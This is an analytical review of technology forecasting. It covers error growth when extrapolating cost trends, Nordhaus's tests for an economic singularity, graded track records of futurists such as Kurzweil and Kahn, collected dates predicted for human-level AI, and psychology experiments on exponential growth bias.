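Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies probably makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it was. They used the full records to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time would not have known. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 technologies they dropped. Experts also forecast it poorly, underestimating American nuclear costs by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

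### How fast the error grows

If the yearly shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error, measured in the natural logarithm of cost, is:

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend.

The τ inside the brackets represents future shocks. Each future year adds an independent shock with variance σ², and these variances sum to σ²τ over τ years. The τ²/m represents error in the estimated trend. The average of m past changes has variance σ²/m, and multiplying that average by τ to make the forecast multiplies its variance by τ². Trend error grows faster because it shifts the forecast in the same direction every year, while future shocks partly cancel each other. It becomes the larger part once the forecast horizon is longer than the record of past changes (τ > m).

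Suppose m = 20 and σ = 0.3. Five years ahead, the sum in brackets is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25. Its square root is 2.5, so one standard deviation is 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 in logarithmic units, or a factor of about 2.

| Years ahead | Future shocks (τ) | Trend error (τ²/m) | One standard deviation, independent shocks | One standard deviation, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 |
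| 10 | 10 | 5 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | Factor of 7 | Factor of 13 |
| 50 | 50 | 125 | Factor of 50 | Factor of 220 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 | Factor of 1,500 | Factor of 22,000 |

About a third of outcomes should fall outside one standard deviation in either direction. A σ of 0.3 is realistic for computer hardware. Farmer and Lafond estimated 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for memory chips, compared with 0.15 for solar panels and about 0.1 or less for most chemicals. Technologies that improved faster generally did so less steadily.

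Errors in dates look much smaller than errors in quantities, as with Moravec's brain estimate. If a quantity keeps doubling every two years, it grows by a factor of 1,500 in only about 21 years.

The last column allows for shocks that persist from one year into the next. With independent shocks, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as those Farmer and Lafond observed. They could match the observed errors by assuming that 63 percent of each shock carries over into the following year's change. A surprise rise of 10 percent in one year then adds about 6 percent in the next. Over long horizons, this nearly doubles the variance of the forecast errors.

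Farmer and Lafond chose the figure of 63 percent because it fitted the errors. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the individual records, the average was only about 25 percent, but the records are too short to show which figure is right. With the higher figure, the model predicted the spread of errors well at nearly all horizons up to 20 years. Forecasts also improved when they estimated the trend from more yearly changes, as expected if the trends were fairly stable. Their main results use up to 16 changes. A further check with up to 35 gave similar results, though only five technologies had long enough records. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

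### Forecasts checked against later data

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10 percent a year, with a 5 percent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast works out to about 27 cents in 2024. By then, Chinese factories were selling panels for around 10 cents, far below the central forecast but within its 95 percent range.

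Farmer and Lafond had less success predicting the amount of solar energy. They calculated that if its growth continued, solar would supply 20 percent of energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 it supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is just part of energy use. They had cautioned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. The International Energy Agency scenario they criticized, in which solar panels supply 16 percent of electricity in 2050, now looks too slow.

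*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes several other tests. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later values fell within their forecast range, though four years is an easy test for such a long-running trend. In a study of aircraft, equations that biologists use for interacting species gave better forecasts than either Moore's law or logistic curves. In a 2021 comparison covering six energy technologies, all the methods, including expert judgment and Moore's and Wright's laws, tended to underestimate how quickly costs would fall. Farmer and Lafond's longer forecasts erred slightly in the other direction, so neither study justifies a general correction for optimism or pessimism.

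### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Even a perfect forecast of computer prices wouldn't show whether cheap computing will speed up the rest of the economy. William Nordhaus (2017) looked for early signs of such a speedup in American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defining the singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but the economy had seen no comparable change.

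As Hanson had argued in 1998, production also needs scarce inputs such as labor and energy, so Nordhaus asked how easily information can replace them. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, information takes up a growing share of businesses' costs as it gets cheaper, and the economy comes to depend on its fastest-improving input. If it is below one, that share shrinks and the scarce inputs hold back growth.

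In one simulation, Nordhaus kept labor constant, made capital 10 percent more productive each year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were rising by 200 percent a year even though almost all income went to the owners of capital. The growth rate in this model keeps rising, but output remains finite at every date.

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest, which would make total consumption grow faster. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, products with rapidly falling prices instead tended to lose a little of their share. This slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests on production.

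| Expected sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor (elasticity above one) | Elasticity close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
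| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | It has grown slightly more slowly than output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | The share has grown, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity surges in industries that use information technology, revealing gains that official statistics miss | No broad surge | Negative |

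The first version of the paper, Nordhaus (2015), also tested whether capital goods were getting cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate, and whether wage growth was speeding up. It found neither, and real wage growth had slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent a year between 2000 and 2013. Hanson, who expects much faster growth, noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that the evidence went against four of the model's six predictions.

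These results are good evidence that no singularity had begun by 2014, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth becomes explosive once capital receives about 80 percent of income. He estimated that this would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years, by extending the trend in capital's share since 2000 for another 85 years. This extrapolation has the same weakness as the forecasts he was testing. With 15 past changes and a horizon of 85 years, the error formula implies that error in the estimated trend contributes more than five times as much variance as future shocks. Some economists also suspect that much of the rise in capital's share comes from housing or faulty measurement.

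The elasticity could also change. Past data reflect what computers could do at the time, and a machine that could do most jobs would replace labor far more easily. Nordhaus recognized that superintelligent machines might automate tasks faster than people could invent new ones, but he called this highly speculative. In an online discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that the tests used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions, but still thought slow productivity growth was evidence against a singularity soon. That seems fair, since faster growth would have to appear eventually, whichever model is right.

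### Would the trend have survived a different history?

Stuart Armstrong's 2012 online essay *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* proposes a test for forecasts that extend a pattern without explaining its cause. The forecaster imagines realistic alternative histories in which the past pattern changes but the predicted event still happens on the same date, or in which the event's date changes but the pattern stays the same. If such histories are easy to find, the pattern is a poor guide to the event.

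Armstrong thought Hanson's growth eras failed this test. With more animals suitable for domestication, people might have started farming much earlier, which would change Hanson's forecast without making brains any easier to copy. Or if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice for scanning, and researchers might have emulated them in the 1960s or 1970s with no change in earlier economic growth. He also thought Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns failed for similar reasons. It includes the history of life on Earth, so the pattern would have changed if a few asteroid impacts had been different.

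Moore's law passed the test. Armstrong considered scarcer silicon, an early bankruptcy at Intel and weaker demand for computers, but none of these would clearly have stopped the trend. It had already survived changes in technology, culture and use.

Some readers thought history could have varied less than Armstrong supposed. One argued that steam engines and mathematicians would not have been enough to give ancient Greece an industrial revolution. Britain also had cheap coal and joint-stock companies. Even an industrial revolution 2,000 years earlier would have shortened the farming era only from about 12,000 years to 10,000, which might move Hanson's date by a decade. Another reader pointed out that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years. If these inventions had a common cause, the timing of Hanson's eras may be less accidental than it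 looks.

Others objected that Armstrong had treated Moore's law too leniently, and one commenter complained that he had not challenged it the way he challenged the other two models. Armstrong replied that he had used only the kinds of events that each model already covered. Kurzweil's history includes asteroid impacts, he argued, so a few more should not break his model. Moore's law covers a much narrower subject, and real recessions had not disturbed it. He conceded that a worldwide communist takeover might, because there was some evidence that communist countries' own computer industries had not followed it.

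This reply explains the difference in treatment, but a trend still passes the test more easily when its causes are poorly understood. Armstrong acknowledged that nobody really knew what caused Moore's law, which makes it hard to imagine what would have stopped it. Bloom and colleagues have since shown how much research it took to keep chips improving. If fewer people had bought computers and less money had gone into research, the doubling time would probably have been longer. Armstrong's version of Moore's law also included processing speed, and clock speeds had stalled about ten years before he wrote.

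Another commenter thought the test mostly reflected the number of past cases, about 25 for Moore's law and four for Hanson's model. That difference is a reason to trust Moore's law more than Hanson's model, at least for the next few doublings, though counting cases doesn't replace the test.

### When the trend itself changes

The error formula holds only if the average trend and the typical shock stay the same. If a trend had, for illustration, a 2 percent chance of ending each year, whether because of a physical limit, falling demand or a war, it would have a 90 percent chance of lasting five years, a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 and a 13 percent chance of lasting 100. An annual risk too small to matter much in a five-year forecast can therefore easily make a fifty-year forecast wrong.

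Farmer and Lafond's records include several clear changes of trend, which contributed to the errors they measured. We therefore have some idea of how much such changes affect forecasts of up to 20 years. Farmer and Lafond also tried horizons of up to 73 years and found much the same results. But every test forecast more than 34 years ahead is for a single product, American milk, because the second-longest records among their 53 technologies, for magnesium and aluminum, cover only 40 years, and the first six are used to make the first forecast.

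Someone who extends a hardware trend by five or ten years can rely on thousands of such tests, and should allow for an error of roughly three- to fivefold. A forecast of computing power in 2075 has no comparable record of tests, so it needs an argument about causes, such as Moore's 1975 estimate of how much more each source of growth could contribute.

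## How past forecasts scored

A hindcast can test a formula but not the judgments people add to it, such as what buyers will do with a cheaper machine. Researchers and bloggers have tested those judgments by marking old predictions right or wrong. Scores for Kurzweil's predictions alone range from 7 to 94 percent, so the marking needs as much scrutiny as the forecasts.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

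In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Because they published the whole list in advance, nobody could later pick out only the successes.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experienced technologists independently rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking). A 3 meant that the innovation might still arrive. About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

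He also sorted the list into nine fields. Computers and communications scored about 80 percent, so the other fields together scored below 45 percent. The panel gave some of its highest ratings to cheap high-capacity communication and "pervasive business use of computers". It gave its lowest to human hibernation, missile defense and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

The economist John Kay (1998) noticed the same contrast in *The future is not what it used to be*. Someone in 1966 who extrapolated from the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. The projection would have been too low only in electronics. Kay suggested that rapid change in this one sector may have misled people into thinking everything was changing quickly.

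Albright's result is good evidence that computing was easier to forecast than most technology, but vague wording also made the forecasts easier to score as correct. Kahn and Wiener's "pervasive business use of computers" contains no number, so it could be scored as correct even if they had greatly underestimated how many computers there would be. The electronics company RCA made that error in 1968. It correctly predicted that computers would spread, but said the United States might have as many as 220,000 by 2000. By 1989 the country had an estimated 45 million, about 200 times that number.

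### Why a score is hard to interpret

In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) found it hard to say whether 45 percent was a good result. Nobody in 1967 had asked other experts to estimate the chances of the same 100 innovations, so there is no baseline. Many items were also vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and the panel disagreed most about those. The book also includes a disclaimer that it does not try to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, although it contains hundreds of statements that read like predictions.

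Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their main list of 100 innovations. They could have meant that most of the innovations had a good chance, rather than that nine in ten would arrive. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser translates this into probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. They must therefore have considered the innovations on the main list more than 83 percent likely, yet fewer than half arrived on time. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a hard general-knowledge question are usually right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

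Muehlhauser's wider 2019 survey ran into similar problems. Holden Karnofsky mentions two further studies from it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, with accuracy rates of 76 and 37 percent, and says such figures mean little without knowing how difficult the predictions were. A consulting firm working for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where both men worked, looked for features that would identify the better forecasts in advance. Mullins reports in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* that the firm could not build a model to predict accuracy. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, so there was no general bias to correct.

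### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh split those for 2009 into 172 statements for *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), a set of case studies. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, they recruited volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum, and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people signed up and nine took part. Each was told to grade the statements in a different random order, so that nobody would grade only the easy ones. Volunteers could count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011.

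The volunteers rated 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true (27 percent true and 15 percent weakly true). They rated 46 percent false or weakly false and could not classify the rest. A separate group, working under looser rules, rated 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues considered 42 percent impressive for such specific predictions.

Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, and the result was much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the ratings as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, with 10 percent undecided. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These were all about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing sense of touch.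 The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

A forecast's score also depends on when it is graded. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019 but seemed to come true a few months later, when the pandemic closed schools and offices. A grader in 2020 might have given him credit for a change that his argument about technology had not predicted.

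Kurzweil defends his record in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Armstrong and colleagues cite two reviews that he commissioned or made himself, which scored him at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The second total, 86 percent, includes 12 predictions that he called "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two late. The volunteers also allowed two extra years, so counting late predictions can't explain why their figure was half of his.

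Vague wording explains some of the gap. A commenter on the results of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that charitable readers will find a vague prediction basically true and strict readers will not. The commenter also argued that honest misunderstandings count against a forecaster, because a randomly garbled prediction will usually be false. The volunteers grading the 2019 predictions disagreed most about whether computing would be everywhere, so that "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue", which depends on which students one has in mind.

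### Luu and Karnofsky

The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, graded predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He took the predictions as written and counted near misses as wrong. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7 percent. Kaku got 3 percent on the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10 percent on *Futurewise* (1998). Several others had made too few clear predictions to score.

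Luu then looked for people who had done better. The programmer Steve Yegge had scored four and a half out of nine on predictions from 2004, or seven or eight with credit for getting the general direction right. Luu concluded that good forecasters knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas, often exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood. He acknowledged that picking the successful forecasters from memory could bias the comparison.

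Karnofsky wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had the research firm Arb search about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and grade hundreds of them. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got 44 percent right, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road.

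These percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Counting them all as wrong lowers the scores to 35, 40 and 28 percent. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb used the same author's average instead. Luu found that Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" a passage that only asked whether computers might spoil professional sports. A question can't be false, so it shouldn't count as a successful prediction.

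| Forecasts | Who chose them | Who graded them | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener for 2000 | The forecasters | Albright's panel of eight | 45% |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | Armstrong and colleagues, from one book | Nine volunteers | 42%, including "weakly true" |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | Kurzweil | Kurzweil | 86% |
| Kurzweil for 2019 | Armstrong, from the same book | 34 volunteers | 24%, including "weakly true" |
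| Kurzweil, various dates | Wikipedia's editors | Luu | 7% |
| Dixon | Luu, from one book | Luu | 10% |
| Kaku | Luu, from part of one book | Luu | 3% |
| Clarke, 30 years or more ahead | Arb | Arb's graders | 47% |
| Asimov, 30 years or more ahead | Arb | Arb's graders | 44% |
| Heinlein, 30 years or more ahead | Arb | Arb's graders | 32% |

Luu and Karnofsky disagree even when they use the same data. Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", partly because of the volunteers' ratings. Luu objected to adding up everyone's ratings, because volunteers could skip statements. He instead averaged the ratings for each of the 105 statements about 2019 and found that only 3 of the averages rounded to "true".

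But averaging also leaves only 32 statements, or 30 percent, close to "false", compared with 52 percent of the individual ratings. When volunteers disagree, their average moves toward the middle of the scale, so Luu's 3 percent is the share of statements that almost everyone considered true. Skipped statements can't have affected the 2019 result much, since 24 of 34 volunteers graded every statement. Skipping was a bigger problem in the 2009 exercise, where two people supplied more than half the ratings, but giving all nine volunteers equal weight changes the result by only about one percentage point.

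Karnofsky and Luu still disagree, mostly about what a forecast is for. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make interesting long-range predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right, and a score of 40 to 50 percent is good enough for that. A government could use a list of such predictions to decide which possibilities to study. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on a prediction as written, and the same score is poor for that purpose, especially if the forecaster sounded certain. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident.

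He expects current forecasts of advanced AI to do better, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and express their uncertainty as probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is no better than the guesses behind it. In one prominent model, the estimated chance of transformative AI ranges from 34 to 88 percent depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025, and Luu found little support for the price decline used in the model. His criticism applies to any AI forecast that depends on extrapolating hardware prices far into the future.

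### Dates for human-level AI

The largest collection of AI forecasts discussed here could not be graded in the same way, because most of the predicted dates had not arrived. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), researchers collected 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which said when AI would match humans. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. If a forecaster gave a date only for AI slightly above or below human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

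More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years in the future. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. If people name a date some 20 years away whenever they are asked, the date is poor evidence about AI. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that forecasters may favor this range because it makes the work sound important without the risk of being proved wrong soon. They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The data don't support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

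The 15 failures don't give a failure rate, because no prediction in the collection could yet have succeeded. The spread of the predicted dates is more informative, with a standard deviation of 26 years when dates after 2100 are excluded. If these dates followed a bell curve, at least seven in ten would miss the true date by more than a decade, whatever it turned out to be.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, which would mean that expertise didn't help. The result came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, say, a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and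 Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them. People working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 percent of cases, futurists in 47 percent and other AI researchers in 27 percent. Among everyone else, only 13 percent chose that range, and half expected to wait more than 75 years. The groups differed, but the samples are small and the comparison doesn't show which group was right.

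Expertise did not prevent a bad forecast in 1955, when four leading researchers proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. One of them had designed the IBM 701, a computer with about nine kilobytes of memory. The four expected ten people to make a significant advance within two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judge the forecast badly wrong but reasonable at the time. Computers already did calculations that had required highly skilled people, and nobody had good reason to think that understanding a sentence would be harder.

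Armstrong and colleagues chose the cases and judged them without a scoring scale, and sometimes they had to supply the prediction themselves. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could converse perfectly in Chinese without understanding a word. His argument places no limit on what machines can do, but Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from his paper, including that the rule-based AI of his day would fail. They judged two correct and one too early to call. They also assessed Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives that advanced AI might develop, such as protecting itself and gathering resources. They found good support for the claim that AI could develop these drives, but less for the claim that it would.

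### Predicted limits that computers passed

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI researchers' optimism in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He had no background in computing, but he was right that early successes would give way to disappointment and that computers would have great trouble with ambiguous language. He went further, writing that "the boundary may be near" and that researchers could do nothing directly toward building intelligent machines with digital computers.

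By 2014, digital computers had beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and could translate most passages understandably. Dreyfus later denied having claimed that AI's achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues graded what he had written in 1965, just as they had graded what Kurzweil wrote in 1999.

Other predicted limits failed in similar ways. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at the game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 19 years later. Kaku expected chipmakers to reach the limit of printing circuits with ultraviolet light and switch to X-rays or electron beams. They instead switched to ultraviolet light of a much shorter wavelength.

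Some doubters underestimated demand. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites Ken Olsen, who led the computer maker DEC, as doubting the need for computers. He was talking about computers in the home, and he later said he had meant machines that would run the household. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft saw "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

We remember these examples because they failed, so they can't tell us how often doubters are wrong. None of the reviews that graded forecasts started from a complete list of predicted limits. Luu took a quick look at well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the period to "the 1970s and 1980s".

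Doubters can do very well if they choose their claims carefully. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against dramatic predictions. One bet was that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, which he won by a month because Britain left on 31 January 2020. Caplan's bets can be settled either way because they have deadlines. Without a deadline, a claim that a machine will never do something is disproved if a machine does it, but no amount of waiting can prove that claim or disprove the claim that a machine will do it eventually.

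### Correct trends and wrong consequences

Many of the failed predictions began with a correct observation about technology. In 1998, Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that people would have many of them at home by 2005. The price did fall, but people bought mobile phones instead. He also thought calls would become so cheap that phone companies would stop tracking them. Luu points out that a record of who called whom takes far less data than the call itself, so keeping it would remain cheap too.

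Kurzweil made a similar mistake about medicine. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In a later review of his predictions, he noted that the cost of reading a unit of DNA had halved every year since 1990, and took this as a sign that medicine had become an information technology. Reading DNA became much cheaper, but researchers still have to find treatments and test them on patients over several years. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his predicted date to 2029.

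His starting figure was also too high. He said life expectancy was already growing by almost half a year every year, but Luu found about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths in poorer countries, and that gain can't continue at the same rate once those countries catch up.

A prediction about consequences usually requires several things to happen on time. The hardware has to become cheap enough, someone has to build a useful product, and people have to want it and be allowed to use it. Kay noted, for example, that automated grocery stores were technically feasible in 1998, but shoppers didn't want them. If each of the four conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the whole prediction would have a 41 percent chance of coming true.

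Armstrong and Sotala make a related distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is steady work by many engineers, which adds up to fairly predictable progress, and Moore's law is their best example. The timing of new ideas can't be predicted this way. A forecaster who expects human-level AI when computers reach a certain speed assumes that the remaining work is grind. Moravec was roughly right about when hardware would improve, but household robots did not arrive when he predicted.

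Computer chess shows how much progress can depend on new ideas in software. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won it with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware mattered far more. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software matters more, because the old programs can't reach that level even on much faster computers.

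## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that most forecasters expect too little because they assume that progress will continue at the pace they have recently seen. He called this the "intuitive linear" view and wrote that the mistake is easy to make because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. His example was a Nobel laureate who had said that nobody would build self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a century at the current pace, but he expected progress to speed up enough to finish it in 25 years.

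Those 25 years have now passed. Chemists have made DNA structures that assemble copies of themselves from prepared parts, but nobody has built the free-living machines that worried people at the time. Still, one missed date doesn't settle whether doubters wrongly assume growth is linear. Psychologists have been testing a similar claim since the 1970s.

### Continuing a series of numbers

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed psychology students at Pennsylvania State University a pollution index that rose each year from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974. They asked the students for an intuitive prediction for 1979. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

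Researchers call this error exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who define it as a tendency "to linearize exponential functions". Kurzweil described it in much the same way. But several mistakes produce answers this low.

| How someone might continue the series | Answer for 1979 |
|---|---|
| Add the latest yearly increase (93) five times | 613 |
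| Let the yearly increase itself grow by 58 each year | 1,483 |
| Multiply by 1.22 every year | 400 |
| Multiply by 2.72 every year (correct) | 22,026 |

Only the first of these is a straight line. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, favor the third explanation. They write that when a quantity grows by a factor of e^b per year, people behave as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α is a person's general willingness to give large numbers and β is the share of the growth rate the person takes into account. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α = 1, a β of 0.2 gives the factor of 1.22 in the table. During the pandemic, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, also found that people made smaller errors with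 raw numbers than with a graph.

Timmers and Wagenaar also tested falling series on 35 students in Utrecht. In one example from their paper, a series that falls from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403 should reach 3 five years later. A straight line through the last two values would drop below zero within a year, so people who extend trends in a straight line should predict too steep a fall. But most of the students predicted too shallow a fall. About a quarter were right, and the students did much better than people do with rising numbers. Any rising trend can be restated as a falling one, for instance by replacing the price of gasoline with the number of liters a dollar buys. A chart of the falling cost of a calculation might therefore mislead people less than a chart of rising computer speed.

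Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* provides more direct evidence. When people in an earlier experiment worked forward one year at a time, they correctly multiplied by the same factor at every step, but the factor they used was too small.

Seeing more values from a curve made people's answers worse. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 students in Leiden three, five or seven values from the same curve and told them to assume the process "goes on uninhibited". Students who saw seven values gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three, probably because people look at the gaps between neighboring values, which are smaller when more values cover the same stretch of the curve.

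Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene later tested 521 people in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022). Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy, perhaps because they mistook them for quadratic curves, as in the second row of the table. Researchers still disagree about how people make these estimates. Kurzweil was right that people underestimate exponential growth, but they probably don't simply draw a straight line, as he claimed.

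### Percentages, doublings and debts

People shown a series of numbers have to work out the growth rate themselves. Schonger and Sele (2021) removed that difficulty in *Intuition and exponential growth* by stating the rate. Participants read that 974 people in a country had caught a disease and that the number was growing by 26 percent a day, then estimated how many there would be in 30 days. In their earlier paper, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele explain that they wanted an intuitive answer and asked participants not to use a calculator.

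A quantity that starts at 974 and grows by 26 percent a day reaches 999,253 after 30 days. The typical participant answered 15,000. At that growth rate the quantity doubles about every three days, or ten times in a month, while an answer of 15,000 allows for only four doublings. Linear extrapolation, which adds 26 percent of 974 (about 253) each day, gives roughly 8,600.

Other participants read the same facts as a doubling time.

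| What participants read | Straight-line answer | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 9 percent a day | 3,600 | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubles every 8 days | 4,600 | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| Grows by 26 percent a day | 8,600 | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 10,700 | 256,000 | 997,376 |

Every median is above the straight-line answer. The errors are much smaller when growth is stated as a doubling time, and for the slower disease the median is then slightly too high. This matters for the dispute about computing because writers usually state Moore's law as a doubling time, the form that people handle best.

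The bias also shows up in household finances. Stango and Zinman used a survey in which American households guessed the interest rate on a hypothetical loan from its repayments. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and pays back $100 a month for a year. The true annual rate is about 35 percent, not the 20 percent found by dividing the $200 of interest by the original loan, because the borrower owes less every month. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, summarize the results as showing that more biased people borrowed more and saved less. This correlation doesn't establish that the bias caused the borrowing, since people who are bad at this kind of arithmetic may have other reasons for being in debt.

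People also tend not to know how wrong they are. In a paid experiment described in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants strongly overestimated their accuracy. A calculator would fix arithmetic errors but not a misunderstanding of how the growth works.

### Correcting the bias in a pandemic

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46 percent.

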